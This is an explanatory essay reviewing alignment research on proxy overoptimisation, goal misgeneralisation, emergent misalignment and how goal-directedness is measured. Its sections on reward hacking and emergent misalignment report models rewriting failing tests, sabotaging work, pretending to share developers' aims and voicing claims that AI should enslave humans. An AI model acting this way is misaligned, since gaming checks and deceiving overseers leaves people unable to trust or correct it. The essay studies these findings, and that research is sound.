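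The danger in this example grows with the amount of search, even if the system's values stay the same. A system that picks one state at random has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on the bad one. If it draws 1,000 states at random and keeps the one it rates highest, the chance is about 0.1%. If it draws a million, the chance is about 63%.

Jenner and Treutlein expect real errors to resemble the misjudged state more than the small, even error. Their main example is the system that tampers with its sensors. They say the differences between people's values, which Grace had used as a benchmark, seem to be the harmless kind, since presumably everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

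Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez were less reassuring about those differences in a recorded conversation about Grace's essay. Fernandez proposed measuring the gap between two people's values by asking how much worse one person would find a universe arranged exactly to the other's liking than one arranged to their own. Both thought the gap would be very large even between the two of them. If they are right, people who agree about which outcomes are disasters can still disagree sharply about which is best, and that disagreement would matter when a powerful optimiser pursues the best outcome.

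### Faces are easy to judge and cheap to get wrong

Fernandez liked this part of Grace's essay, but their conversation brought out two ways in which faces differ from values. First, people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly. If a generated face looks right to everyone who examines it, it is right, because the whole task was to look like a face. But a state of the world can look good and still be terrible, as in Fernandez's example of a guarded diamond, where the diamond may be gone even though the room looks the same to every observer.

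This weakens the argument from faces where it relies on human judgements as training data. If human judges can't tell real success from a convincing imitation, collecting more of their judgements won't teach a system the difference. Better tools for checking might, but then the system's concept could be no more reliable than the tools.

The other difference is how much harm a rare mistake can do. Erdil guessed that one or two in a million images from the website Grace used would look very unrealistic. Such an image harms nobody, and developers can use it to correct the generator. He would not trust the same network to guide a very powerful optimiser. An average error rate does not limit the damage a single error can do, and a powerful enough agent might make an irreversible one. Erdil credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes learning.

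Suppose an agent errs badly in one decision per million. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day, it will make a bad error about once every 100 days. This is excellent performance for an agent that sorts photographs, but it may not be for one that controls a power grid. Developers can turn some high-stakes decisions into low-stakes ones by limiting an agent's permissions or requiring approval for actions that would be hard to reverse.

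### What happens when people search against image classifiers

Researchers have run searches similar to Soares's many times, though mostly on image classifiers rather than on the discriminator of a face generator. His prediction holds up well for ordinary classifiers. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that changing an image to maximise its score for a category leads to "imperceptible and meaningless modifications". For example, the classifier may give the image a high score for "dog" even though a person sees no dog in it.

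The result changes if developers train the classifier to resist such searches. In adversarial training, an attacker takes each training image x, with its correct label y, and looks for the small change δ that most increases the classifier's loss L. The developers then adjust the classifier's parameters θ to do well on the altered image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here r is the largest change the attacker may make. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered ordinary images to raise the scores that a classifier of this kind gave to other categories. The altered images resembled real members of those categories, and this simple method worked for several other image-editing tasks.

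*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) compared what happens when images are changed to raise different classifiers' scores for a target category. With equally large changes, the images came to resemble the target category for an adversarially trained classifier and for one made robust by averaging over random noise, but not for an ordinary one. With a lot of noise, the changed images tended to show one coherent object, and with little noise they showed parts of the object scattered around the picture.

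These experiments are the best evidence against a strong version of Soares's objection, because they show that a learned concept can survive some deliberate search. But the searches stayed within a limited distance of a given image, so they didn't find the highest-scoring image overall. Small changes to an image are also easy to define, which makes it easy to specify what the classifier must resist. Nobody has an equally good measure of small changes to a plan or to the state of the world.

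### Searching against a model of human approval

Reward models are closer to the disputed case, since developers optimise other systems against them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as that optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

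They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The alternative was reinforcement learning with the proxy's score as the reward. They measured how far either method had moved the model's answers from their original distribution using a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed two formulas:

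Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and falls, while in the experiments the proxy's own score generally kept rising. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, it is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

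Their explanation of the fall helps distinguish harmless errors in the proxy from dangerous ones. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent random noise, then under fairly ordinary assumptions selecting on the proxy always raises the gold score, though by less than the proxy suggests. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, half of each apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

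The experiment also provided some support for Grace's side. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit its proxy noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Regularly retraining the proxy on fresh answers should also help. Under Gao and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, k rounds of training add βd log k to the final score. However, penalising the model for moving too far from its original answers did no better than stopping early, which is some evidence against the hope that staying close to typical behaviour solves the problem.

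In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results about twice as well as a simple quadratic. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports over-optimisation in both kinds of training and in selecting among finished answers. A proxy's mistake can be mundane, as in a case described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), where a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

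The newest measurements concern how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They first proved that in a simplified model, no way of using the data can achieve an average gain above

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the term containing M, optimising harder brings no further gain, because the data aren't enough to identify better answers.

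The experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of log M, which increases by only about 40% with 500 times as much data. The pattern held with enough added noise to reverse a third of the labels, though for the smallest proxies log M fitted the results about equally well.

More human feedback therefore makes a proxy safer to optimise against, but with steeply diminishing returns. The measured gains also depend on stopping the optimisation at the right moment. Aouad and colleagues could identify that moment because they had the gold scores, but a developer who had such scores for every answer would not need a proxy. They have not yet tested the result with human preferences or by training a model against the proxy.

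In all of these experiments, the gold standard is another model or, in Rafailov and colleagues' case, GPT-4. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want, the gap that worried Fernandez. They also say that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that can.

None of the experiments included an outcome as bad as the misjudged state in the earlier example. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse that case mathematically and describe conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces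 valuable results. They acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting their objectives are benign. Their theorem supports Soares if advanced agents pursue fixed objectives about outcomes, but Turner's main claim is that advanced agents need not pursue such objectives.

### Experiments that could decide between them

Researchers could settle the original dispute about faces fairly easily. They could freeze a face discriminator, search from random noise with no limit on how far the image may change, and ask people what they see. They could then repeat this with discriminators trained to resist longer and longer searches. If people still saw faces however long the search ran, Soares's objection would be much weaker, at least for images. If every discriminator failed once the search ran longer than those it was trained to resist, then no amount of this training would make the concept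 robust to all searches.

Turner's claim is about what agents do with their concepts, so testing it needs a different experiment. Suppose developers train an agent to keep parcels dry, then search its network and find a printed pattern that makes it judge wet parcels to be dry. They give it access to a printer, let it learn what the pattern does, and gradually give it more time to plan. If agents look for ways to exploit errors in their own concepts, it should print the pattern more often as it plans more. If Turner is right, it should avoid the pattern and look for something that keeps the parcels dry, such as a tarpaulin. Either result would be more informative if it held across several training methods, since Turner's theory implies that an agent trained to care about a judge's score would behave differently.

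No experiment of this size could rule out rare, disastrous errors. To be 95% confident that an agent makes such an error less than once in a million decisions, testers would need to see about 3 million decisions in a row without one. Those decisions would also have to resemble the ones the agent would face in use, including any that arise only once it has more power than its testers have given it.

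## Whether training on a task fixes the goal a system learns

Training rewards what a system does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Researchers have built simple agents with the same ambiguity as the imaginary delivery robot, which might have learned to head for green doors instead of mail rooms, and tested which goal the agents had learned. These experiments suggest that success at a task is weak evidence of a system's goal. Other researchers have trained language models on one narrow task and found that unrelated behaviour changed too, which suggests that training can affect far more than how a system performs the task.

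### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Nobody could have detected this from its training scores, because running to the end had always led to the coin.

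An agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them, so an agent's success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their results are not directly comparable. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found further evidence that the agent reached coins by accident, since its average reward hardly changed when they made the coin invisible.

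Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But a similar agent, trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, continued to rely on the cheese's usual location until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large region.

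Armstrong and colleagues, most of whom worked for or with the company Aligned AI, tried to correct the goal without giving any rewards in the new levels. Their software generated two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end, from data on the agent exploring 50 levels. A person looked at a picture of each and chose the coin. After further training towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The person's choice supplied a single bit of information, which shows how little more was needed to identify the intended goal. But the method works only if the intended goal is among the candidates, and the company has kept its algorithm private.

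### Which goal the agent had learned

"Run to the right" was a guess about the agent's goal. The agent might have had a different goal, such as reaching the tall wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The network also had a critic, which estimated future reward during training and so helped shape the agent's choices. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. One part of the network therefore moved the agent to the right while the critic assigned the most value to being near the wall, and neither tracked the coin. We can predict this agent's behaviour well by treating it as having a goal, but there may be no single goal stored inside it.

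In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was the wrong choice if its trainers had wanted it to seek lines, but nothing in its training had distinguished a preference for lines from a preference for yellow things.

In the experiment most relevant to power-seeking, an agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up another key was nearly always useful. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

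Keys had been useful only as a means, but the agent had learned to collect them whether or not they helped. A more capable agent could learn to seek money or computing power in the same way, without the planning that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. This is only an analogy, since the agent in the maze was very simple, but it suggests how a system could keep pursuing an instrumental goal after it stops being useful.

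Researchers have to rule out incompetence before they call such a failure goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes one way to do this. In its version of the game, an agent could reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys was a sign that it valued keys too much. Agents that opened few chests tended to carry many keys, which suggests they were capable but were using their skill to collect keys instead of opening chests.

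### Cases beyond the coin

Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation more broadly and collected examples from several kinds of system. Under their definition, a system misgeneralises if it can do the intended task in a new situation, perhaps after a little retuning, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The system need not represent that goal internally or desire it.

| System | What its designers intended | What it did in a new situation |
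|---|---|---|
| Agent that learned beside an expert partner | Visit coloured spheres in the right order | Followed a new partner that visited them in the wrong order |
| Agent in a grid with apples, shields and monsters | Collect apples, and use shields against monsters | Went on collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters |
| Agent that chops trees, which regrow faster when more are left | Chop at a sustainable rate | Cut down nearly all the trees before it learned to slow down |
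| Language model shown ten sums with two unknowns each | Ask for unknown values, then give the answer | When asked for 6 + 2, first asked "What's 6?" |

The agent with the bad partner kept following that partner even though it could observe its own rewards becoming more and more negative. A random agent would have done better. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody designed this case to go wrong, whereas they designed many of their other cases to show the effect. Their collection therefore proves that the failure happens but gives little evidence of how often.

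Shah and colleagues also apply the idea to image classifiers. One example comes from a controversial study that claimed to predict from photographs of faces who was a criminal. Critics suggested that the people labelled as non-criminals were smiling and the others were frowning, so the classifier may simply have detected smiles. Shah and colleagues describe this as a misgeneralised goal. By a stricter definition, the classifier has no goal and has learned the wrong category, as in the story about tanks, but the underlying ambiguity is the same.

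A toy example in their paper makes the ambiguity easy to calculate. Alice's assistant learns her taste in flights by finding weights that explain her past choices:

score = a × price + b × stops + c × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. Suppose she picks a non-stop night flight with a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. She scores the three flights −10, −12 and −13. An assistant with weights of 1, −5 and 2 scores them 9, 1 and 3, so it makes the same choice.

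Alice and the assistant next choose between a non-stop day flight at 4 and a non-stop night flight at 9. Alice scores these −4 and −12 and takes the day flight. The assistant scores them 4 and 11 and books the expensive night flight. It wrongly believes that she likes spending money and flying at night, but that belief fit her earlier choice perfectly. A thousand repeats of that choice would not have corrected the belief, but a single choice between two non-stop flights could have.

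*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that if a training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other environments. The result doesn't establish how likely this is.

Greater skill doesn't necessarily correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a separate estimate of what is rewarding. If the estimate is biased, a better model of the world lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

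Most of these experiments used small games, and evidence about language-model agents is less direct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human feedback may reward these agents for appearing correct, and that even a small error in their goals can affect many later actions in a long task. Developers can check each step of an agent's reasoning, but the evidence that this works comes mostly from mathematics, and a sensible step can still serve the wrong objective.

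The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. The reward in CoinRun was correct but ambiguous, whereas these evaluators sometimes rewarded wrong answers. Developers can fix ambiguity by adding training situations in which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour, but that won't help if they reward the wrong behaviour in those situations.

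### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Evidence from language models points in another direction, because training them on a narrow task changed their behavior far beyond that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe this finding, which they first reported in early 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained as an assistant, and trained it further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw and no warning about it.

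The model learned the task and wrote insecure code in over 80% of new cases. In conversations unrelated to programming, its output also began to include claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and violent or illegal advice in reply to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the questions were selected, these rates do not measure how often an ordinary user would see such an answer.

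The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for security flaws, for example to teach a class. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. So the insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depended on the intention the assistant seemed to have.

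A calculation with invented numbers shows why the request could make such a difference. Suppose a malicious assistant would slip an unrequested security flaw into code half the time, and a well-meaning one would do so one time in a hundred. Each unrequested flaw then favours the malicious assistant by 50 to 1. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so the example favours neither. Training can strengthen whichever general pattern makes the examples more likely, although it doesn't actually calculate these odds.

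Other experiments found the same effect with very different training data. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, and it often added numbers such as 666. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the lists without the instruction, and it too gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the lists. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations has produced similar results.

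### What might explain the spread

One explanation is that language models learn many kinds of character from human writing, and that narrow training can strengthen one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for such characters inside the models. As Betley and colleagues summarise it, training on insecure code strengthened a feature (roughly, a recurring pattern of activity in the network) associated with a "toxic persona", and this feature then became active when users asked about other subjects. Related studies have found that suppressing certain directions in a model's internal activity can reduce the misbehaviour. This is better evidence than similar answers alone, because it shows that changing the internal activity changes the behaviour.

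*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow training weakens the effects of a model's earlier safety training. That may contribute, but several results suggest it does not fully account for the misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. If the loss of safety training were the only cause, we would expect the first group to accept those requests and the second to misbehave broadly.

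Betley and colleagues also trained base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Insecure code made these models give misaligned answers much more often than secure code did, although they had no safety training to undo. The exact rates are uncertain because the models answered every question by writing code, and misaligned answers were sometimes hard to distinguish from the insecure code they had learned to write.

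If the explanation in terms of characters is right, it supports part of Carlsmith's view, because a model that becomes something like a villain from human fiction has drawn on human ideas rather than invented alien ones. But it would also mean that an ordinary assistant can learn the wrong human idea from 6,000 examples, none of which mentions evil.

The change is at least partly reversible. According to Betley and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that at least three quarters of the code examples had to be insecure to cause it, and that later training on a smaller number of harmless examples greatly reduced it, even when those examples were about another subject. Stopping training early was less promising. In one model they followed closely, misaligned tendencies grew while its skill at the coding task was still improving, so there was no obvious point when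 it had learned the task without the side effects.

### When a model learns to cheat

Developers can reward bad behaviour by accident, even if they never train a commercial assistant on deliberately insecure code. For example, a coding agent might make a failing test pass by rewriting the test. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on such tricks in harmless tasks also led to wider misalignment.

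Anthropic reported a similar result in November 2025, using coding exercises from the training of its own models. Its researchers gave a model information about possible cheats and then trained it on exercises where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also became more likely to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

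The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less outside them. As in the control where users asked for insecure code, the same rewarded behaviour affected the model's wider conduct differently when the instructions permitted it. Anthropic had chosen exercises that were open to cheating and supplied the knowledge needed to cheat, so we can't infer from the study how often ordinary training would have this result.

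None of this shows that the models acquired a new final goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and for that reason they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. A model can say it would enslave humanity without trying to do so. They also found that the models made more unethical choices in a test based on social decisions and were more willing to deceive, but they caution that their tests may not predict practical harm. The sabotage in Anthropic's study is more worrying because it involved actions, although a model can also commit sabotage because it is playing a hostile character rather than pursuing a stable objective.

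### Natural selection or selective breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that you don't get what you train for. They mainly compare training to natural selection, which did not give people the goal of spreading their genes. They also suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might be so sensitive to the details of training that a second training run would produce different ones.

Paul Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training because it had no intentions, whereas developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers to compare training to breeding animals. He thinks people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the range of situations humans now face. If the friendliest and cleverest people carefully continued the breeding, he thinks it might not fail until people were far more capable than we are.

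A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares answered with the example of the tiger, whose orange coat hides it from deer in a green forest because deer can't easily tell orange from green. The coat is conspicuous to humans, whose eyesight played little part in its selection. Developers might similarly produce a system that looks good in every way they check but is bad in some way they don't. Even deliberate breeding has side effects, as when people bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

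The experiments partly support both sides. CoinRun is a clear case of the tiger problem, since the trainers had not checked whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. But once they noticed the problem, they could largely correct it by changing 2% of the levels, much as a breeder would. Emergent misalignment resembles the pug's breathing problems, an unwanted trait that comes along with the selected one. It surprised experienced researchers, which is a reason to doubt that developers can anticipate such side effects. Christiano's breeders have to notice a problem while they can still correct it, which is harder for AI developers if a system behaves well whenever they are watching.

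### Whether to count the possible goals

Pessimists sometimes argue that developers will probably get a network without the intended goal, because many different networks would pass any test the developers set and very few of those networks have that goal. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this counting argument. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that networks never work on new data, because there are vastly more ways to fit a set of training photographs and fail on other photographs than to succeed on both. Yet trained networks routinely classify new photographs well.

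Counting the goals that fit the training data is misleading because it ignores inductive bias, such as training's tendency to find simple rules. Suppose 1,000 possible goals fit the data and only one is intended. Counting gives the intended goal a 0.1% chance of being learned. Now suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance. If the intended goal takes 10 bits and all the others take 25, the intended goal's chance is about 97%. But if just one of the others takes 8 bits, the intended goal's chance falls to about 20%.

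The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the dispute depends on how simple the wrong goals are compared with the right one. Even a large number of wrong goals hardly matters if they are all complicated, but a single one matters a great deal if it is simpler than the right goal, as "run to the right" probably is compared with "find the coin". Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins that are easier to recognise than the real goal or that occur more often.

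Defenders of the pessimistic view accept that training favours simple rules, but reply that nobody knows how to choose data whose simplest explanation is the goal we want. One critic agreed that this is a serious problem, but insisted that pessimists should make this argument about data directly instead of suggesting that training could produce almost anything. He added that separate training runs often yield surprisingly similar networks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the results are chaotic.

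The critics have the better evidence on this point. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents several times from different random starting points, and the agents consistently learned the same wrong goals. Consistent errors are better than random ones, because researchers can study them and learn to predict them. But the result still undermines the assumption that a correct reward will produce the intended goal.

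Critics also argue that developers can get a good idea of what a model will learn by looking at its data, at least while people produce most of it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* gives a reason for caution as models generate more of the data. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, though a person reading them would presumably have seen nothing wrong.

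### What a narrow task can reveal

The CoinRun results support the main premise of the argument from human-set tasks, that a system would score about the same whatever it would pursue if left to choose. The agent that ran to the end behaved just like one pursuing the coin until somebody moved the coin. Its trainers learned about its goal from this change in the task, and could not have learned the same thing from more success on the original levels.

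But results from language models are evidence that training on a task set by people can change what a system does elsewhere, contrary to what people sometimes conclude. Betley and colleagues set a narrow task, supplied every example and defined success, yet the model changed in ways they had not chosen. Two models could learn from the same insecure programs and still behave very differently in conversation because the users in their training data had made different requests. We could learn much more about that difference from a description of the training conversations than from a test of how well each model wrote insecure code.

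This affects a face recogniser much less than a language model. A recogniser doesn't hold conversations or choose actions, so training can change little beyond the categories it learns. A language model's network also contains ideas about honesty, cruelty and deceit, and training on a narrow task can strengthen any of them. Anyone predicting what such a model would do with more freedom should therefore ask what its training examples had in common besides the task, and then test it in situations where the things it might have learned from them would lead to different behaviour.

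## Whether goal-directedness can be measured apart from capability

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses the capabilities it has to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. A task score can't isolate it, because a skilled agent that gives up early can score the same as a limited one that uses everything it knows. For example, a coding agent that fails to fix a bug may have lacked the skill, or may have had it and not used it.

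The distinction matters when inferring goals from competence. If new agents do better only because they know more, their scores are not evidence that they would pursue goals more persistently than older agents did. If they do better because they use a larger share of their ability, Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about determined planners apply to them more closely.

### Comparing results with abilities

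Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's results with the results it would get if it made full use of its capabilities:

GD = (actual − random) / (capable − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of random actions, and "capable" is the average result the model would get if it fully used its capabilities. A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it fully uses its capabilities, even if it does the task imperfectly.

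Nobody can observe the "capable" figure directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If the blocks are 7, 8 and 9 cm tall and the model measures each one once, the 7 cm block will look taller than the 8 cm block about 17% of the time. If it averages nine readings of each, this falls to about 0.2%.

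The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. A simulation then adds errors from that record to the true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and calculates the tower's true height. The average height over 10,000 simulations is the "capable" figure.

With blocks of 7, 8 and 9 cm, the possible two-block towers are 15, 16 and 17 cm tall, so random choices average 16 cm. Suppose a model's simulated towers average 16.9 cm and its real ones average 16.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.6 − 16) / (16.9 − 16), or about 0.67. A second model might be worse at measuring, so that its simulated towers average only 16.6 cm. If its real towers also average 16.6 cm, its goal-directedness is 1, even though both models built equally tall towers on average.

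Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Besides the tallest-tower task, the models had to work out how to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced their action with a random one or inserted a Wikipedia passage. A fourth task combined all of this with measuring.

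Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor arrangement without taking them.

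Because a long conversation can make a model worse at everything, the researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling, except for the Gemini models. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task, although all the tasks used blocks. The models are also old now, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

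Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Everitt and colleagues report that even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed. This assessment is more negative than their finding that the same model was close to fully goal-directed on this task, perhaps because it fell further short with five blocks than it did on average.

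The method assumes that models apply themselves more fully to small subtasks than to large tasks. A model that held back equally on both would look incapable but fully goal-directed. A low score is also ambiguous, because the formula measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their output short, so a model that stops measuring early may be strongly pursuing brevity instead.

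### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start instead from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over random guessing. For a single choice among n actions, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(action) − log(1/n)]

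where P_β(action) is the probability that the assumed goal gives to the action the system actually took. The number β sets how strongly the imagined agent favours actions that serve the goal, and the formula uses whichever β predicts best, so the system needn't be perfect to score above zero. "Maximum entropy" means that the prediction is otherwise as random as possible. If a mouse runs towards cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and MEG is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores log 2, about 0.69, and one that runs at random scores 0.

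MEG helps explain why success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues studied agents that crossed a grid to reach a target. When the researchers widened the target from one square to four, MEG for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving around the grid would have reached it anyway.

However, MEG doesn't separate goals from capability. A hungry mouse that can't smell the cheese will run the wrong way half the time and score 0. Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including this one, for that reason. MEG also depends on which situations the researchers observe. On the original CoinRun levels, for example, the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level would predict the agent's moves equally well.

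The researchers also have to decide which outcomes to consider. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and criticises both their measure, MEG, and attempts to find goals inside a system. That conclusion seems too strong. Researchers choose whether to test the hypothesis that a mouse is seeking cheese, but how well that hypothesis predicts the mouse's behaviour is a matter of fact.

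### Looking inside an agent

An agent that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing its goal only weakly, or it may be mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour to try to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B had to move one square at a time to a goal square on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. It received the whole grid as text before each move.

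On grids without obstacles, all of the model's moves lay on a shortest route to the goal, but in the most maze-like grids only about two thirds did. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

The agent had more trouble with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. In a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Langosco and colleagues' agent had also collected useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that their model had learned from text to associate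 keys with progress in a game.

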